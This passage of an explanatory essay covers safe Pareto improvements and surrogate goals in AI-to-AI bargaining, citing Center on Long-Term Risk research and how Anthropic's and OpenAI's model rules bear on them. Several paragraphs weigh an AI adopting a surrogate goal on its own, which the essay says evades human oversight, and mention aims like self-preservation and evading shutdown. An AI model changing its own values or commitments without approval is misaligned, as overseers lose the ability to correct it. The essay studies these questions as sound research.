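Some indirect evidence suggests that models would disagree about such a clause. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between competing values, and asked three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules. The judges' agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The requests were designed to cause conflicts, so agreement is probably higher in ordinary cases. The definition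 of a surrogate goal is also more precise than a principle such as assuming good intentions. But an AI would use the exception in an unfamiliar emergency, with nobody to correct its interpretation.

Wrongly concluding that humans can't be reached would usually do less damage than mistaking a harmful goal for a surrogate goal. An AI that adopts a real surrogate goal when it could have asked first has evaded oversight, but its other aims are intact. If the goal is harmful, the AI may act on it for as long as it runs.

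Developers could avoid the worse mistake by approving one surrogate goal in advance and allowing the AI to activate it only after losing contact. Or they could install the goal while they are still in charge, which would remove the need for an exception. Installing it early would also avoid the risk that the AI adopts the goal in the middle of a war, too late to affect the threats that matter.

### Losing the option or the incentive

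A rule that prevents an AI from adopting a surrogate goal is an example of what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls implementation lock-out, in which agents lose the ability to carry out an SPI. In incentive lock-out, agents can still carry one out, but at least one party no longer has a good reason to agree to it. The table gives examples of both.

| Developer's decision | Possible result | Type of lock-out |
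|---|---|---|
| Forbid unapproved changes of values, even after contact is lost | The agent cannot adopt a surrogate goal when nobody can approve it | Implementation |
| Bind the agent to real retaliation after every breakdown | The agent cannot accept a milder substitute | Implementation |
| Let the agent demand more because an SPI would soften a breakdown | The other side refuses to take part | Incentive |
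| Wait until the other side has made its commitments | The other side has less reason to agree | Incentive |

Someone reading a developer's rules could spot the first two decisions. The decision to let an agent demand more is harder to detect, because it could result from many small training choices, none of them explicitly about SPIs.

Even if nobody rules SPIs out, agents may adopt them only after a conflict has started. The Center emphasizes this danger less than the danger of ruling SPIs out, because it expects that asking companies to keep the option open will be less controversial than asking them to make SPIs a priority.

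### Demands that anticipate an SPI

Incentive lock-out can result from the moral hazard described earlier, in which an agent demands more because it expects an SPI to soften a breakdown. To prevent this, a wary counterpart might impose two conditions, participation independence and foreknowledge independence.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, and so satisfies participation independence. But the agent would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. Its demand therefore depends on what it expected the counterpart to do, which violates foreknowledge independence.

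A made-up example shows why both conditions have supporters. The resource is worth 100. The counterpart always accepts an even split, but accepts an offer of 40% only seven times out of ten. If it refuses, a real conflict gives each side −50, while the milder conflict under the SPI gives each side 30.

| Agent's demand | Does the counterpart take part? | Agent expects | Counterpart expects |
|---|---|---|---|
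| 50% | Makes no difference | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | Yes | 51 | 37 |
| 60% | No | 27 | 13 |

An agent that expects the counterpart to take part will demand 60%, because doing so gets it 51 rather than 50. If it expected a real conflict after a refusal, it would settle for half.

Once the agent has fixed its demand at 60%, the counterpart does better by taking part, receiving 37 instead of 13. The argument for participation independence is that joining does not weaken the counterpart's bargaining position if the agent's demand is the same either way. But the counterpart would have received 50 if the agent had never expected an SPI. If the counterpart stays out, perhaps because its own developer has ruled out SPIs, both sides do much worse than under an even split.

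Foreknowledge independence would keep the agent's demand at 50%. An agent that meets this condition does not demand more because it expects an SPI, so it cannot cause extra conflicts with outsiders that way. The Center reports that some SPI researchers consider the condition important, although the precise argument for it is less clear. Its formal definitions of both conditions, which it describes as provisional, restrict how the agent chooses its demands and also require that applying the SPI leave those demands unchanged.

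### Why the order of training matters

Developers will find it hard to guarantee foreknowledge independence because it covers decisions made long before any negotiation. As with concession rates, installing the surrogate goal first may solve this problem, since the agent would already care about burnt money when it sets its own demands.

The evidence on further training suggests the opposite order, with the surrogate goal installed last so that later updates don't weaken it. A developer could try to satisfy both requirements by installing the goal early, letting the agent settle how it bargains, and then reinstalling the goal after each update without making the agent a tougher bargainer. Nobody has tested whether this works.

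How much the order matters depends on two questions that the Center on Long-Term Risk has not answered: whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and which bargaining decisions developers should leave to agents that already have surrogate goals. Timing would also matter more if other kinds of SPI, unlike surrogate goals, turned out to need better verification than agents can provide.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

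Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. None of the rules discussed here mentions surrogate goals or SPIs, so one has to infer how the rules would apply to either.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives its highest priority to human oversight. During the current period of AI development, Claude must not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI's dispositions and actions, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude might have harmful values that people need to correct.

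A Claude model that secretly gave itself a surrogate goal while people were available would probably violate this rule. The case where nobody can be reached is less clear, because the rule forbids undermining oversight and there may be no oversight to undermine. The rule is also broader than a ban on changing values, because it covers dispositions and actions as well. It therefore applies to a concession-equivalent policy, which a ban on changing values might allow because the policy changes how an agent responds to threats but not what it cares about.

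OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025. The section rules out aims such as self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating resources. A surrogate goal that an agent invented for itself would conflict at least with the section's title, even if the agent adopted the goal to protect its user.

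These rules obstruct Bob much less. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into certain categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. A prompt telling an agent to treat burnt money like negative advertisements would normally fall outside these categories. Anthropic likewise lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, change Claude's responses within limits. The rules therefore mainly obstruct agents that would change themselves, which current agents have little need to do.

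Anthropic gives a reason to be cautious about training a surrogate goal into a model. It believes that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. For instance, a model trained always to recommend professional help might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A model trained to give in when someone burns their own money might conclude that it is easily pushed around. Anthropic tries to explain the rules it wants Claude to follow, partly because it thinks unexplained rules generalise worse. A developer could explain a surrogate goal in the same way.

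**Binding commitments.** The September 2025 revision also added principles for agents that act in the world. OpenAI compares such an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The agent may only take actions, pursue subgoals and incur costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible alternatives.

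These principles should discourage an agent from rashly binding its user to real retaliation. But a commitment to a token game is also hard to reverse, so an agent that follows the principles might avoid that too. The user can resolve this by agreeing to the commitment, but only if someone explains it to them in time.

The agreed scope could also interfere with a surrogate goal. Suppose Bob authorises his agent to concede up to $150 to prevent harm to his business. The agent may then give in to Alice's threat of advertisements but not to her threat to burn money, because burning money doesn't harm the business. For the surrogate goal to work, Bob would have to authorise the same concessions for both threats.

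**Threats and blackmail.** The passages described here contain no specific rule about when to give in to a threat. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but says that rules make more sense where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation, which could include extortion. If a developer therefore trained its agent never to give in, a surrogate goal would have nothing to deflect. If the developer relied on judgement instead, the agent could respond to the details of each threat, but Alice would find it harder to predict whether the agent would treat the surrogate threat the same as the original one. Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

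The rules might have more effect on an agent that acts for the threatener. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be, including harm to people outside the conversation. On that basis, an agent working for Alice should find burning her own money less objectionable than ruining Bob's business. It might well refuse to help with either threat, but if it was willing to make threats at all, its developer's rules would already push it towards the surrogate one.

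The honesty rules could make a surrogate goal more believable. Claude should almost never lie or actively deceive anyone, though it may decline to reveal things. If Alice asked a Claude-based agent whether it had a surrogate goal, the agent could decline to answer but should not falsely claim to have one. This helps only if Alice trusts that training made the agent follow these rules, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

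The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models. Some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it, so a model built for high-stakes negotiations might have different rules.

Rules like these are easier to change than an agent's binding promises. OpenAI lists revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026, and *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, on the aggregator site Releasebot, lists another in October 2026. A company that discovered a conflict with SPIs could add a sentence to its rules. The more lasting danger is that an agent acts on the old rules before anyone notices the conflict, or that people lose the ability to revise them.

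### Cheap precautions and how they could backfire

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to write an accessible case for preserving the option of SPIs, aimed at technical staff who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments. The case would include historical precedents, such as single combat between champions in place of a battle, and the important ways these differ from bargaining between AI systems. The Center does not ask AI companies for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

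One precaution is to put good material about SPIs in models' training data. This would take little effort and might prevent mistakes models make because they don't know the idea. The effect on models' decisions is uncertain, because models trained on documents about a value do not always act on that value.

Another is a checklist of simple risk factors that people and AI systems could consult before making a commitment. The Center hopes to derive it from a collection of scenarios in which someone rules out SPIs. It has not published a checklist, but the examples above suggest some questions:

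- Does the commitment fix what an agent demands, or also what happens if the demands conflict?
- Can the agent still adopt a surrogate goal if nobody is available to approve it?
- Would the agent have demanded less if it had expected no SPI?
- Has anyone fixed the agent's bargaining style before deciding whether to give it a surrogate goal?

A checklist would do little against a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. Someone who believes they will lose the dispute if they wait an hour is unlikely to stop to consult one. The Center says it may drop the idea if most of the risk comes from such races, or if making people and AI systems more aware of SPIs would alone prevent the mistakes.

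Models could also delay irreversible commitments until they have considered alternatives. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that interventions against lock-out could have large negative side effects, such as excessively delaying commitments that would have supported an SPI. In Bob's case, if his agent has a credible surrogate goal before Alice commits herself, she can threaten to burn money, and he expects to lose $105. If the agent waits until she has irrevocably committed to the advertisements, the surrogate goal no longer helps, and he expects to lose $195.

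To limit this risk, the Center concentrates on narrow, unambiguous mistakes rather than trying to change how models bargain in general. A developer could also consider what each commitment fixes before deciding whether the agent should delay it, rather than always favoring delay. An agent has good reason to wait before committing to a demand for 60%, since the other side may be doing the same. But it has less reason to wait before adopting a surrogate goal, which may work only if it comes before the agent's other bargaining commitments.

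### What followed the February 2026 workshop

In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. Outside participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and they suggested other ways to make SPIs go well. The organisation used this feedback in its April research agenda, which prioritises model tests and open conceptual questions over a finished pitch to companies.

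By summer, the Center had run its first tests, begun a benchmark that was still unfinished, and published material on how to think about the game theory of SPIs, with more in draft. In its update, it reported no changes to any company's rules or training. Because it had so few people working on SPIs, it turned to recruiting and planned a four-week online course for August, followed by an optional paid project. One of its eight summer research fellows was working on SPIs.
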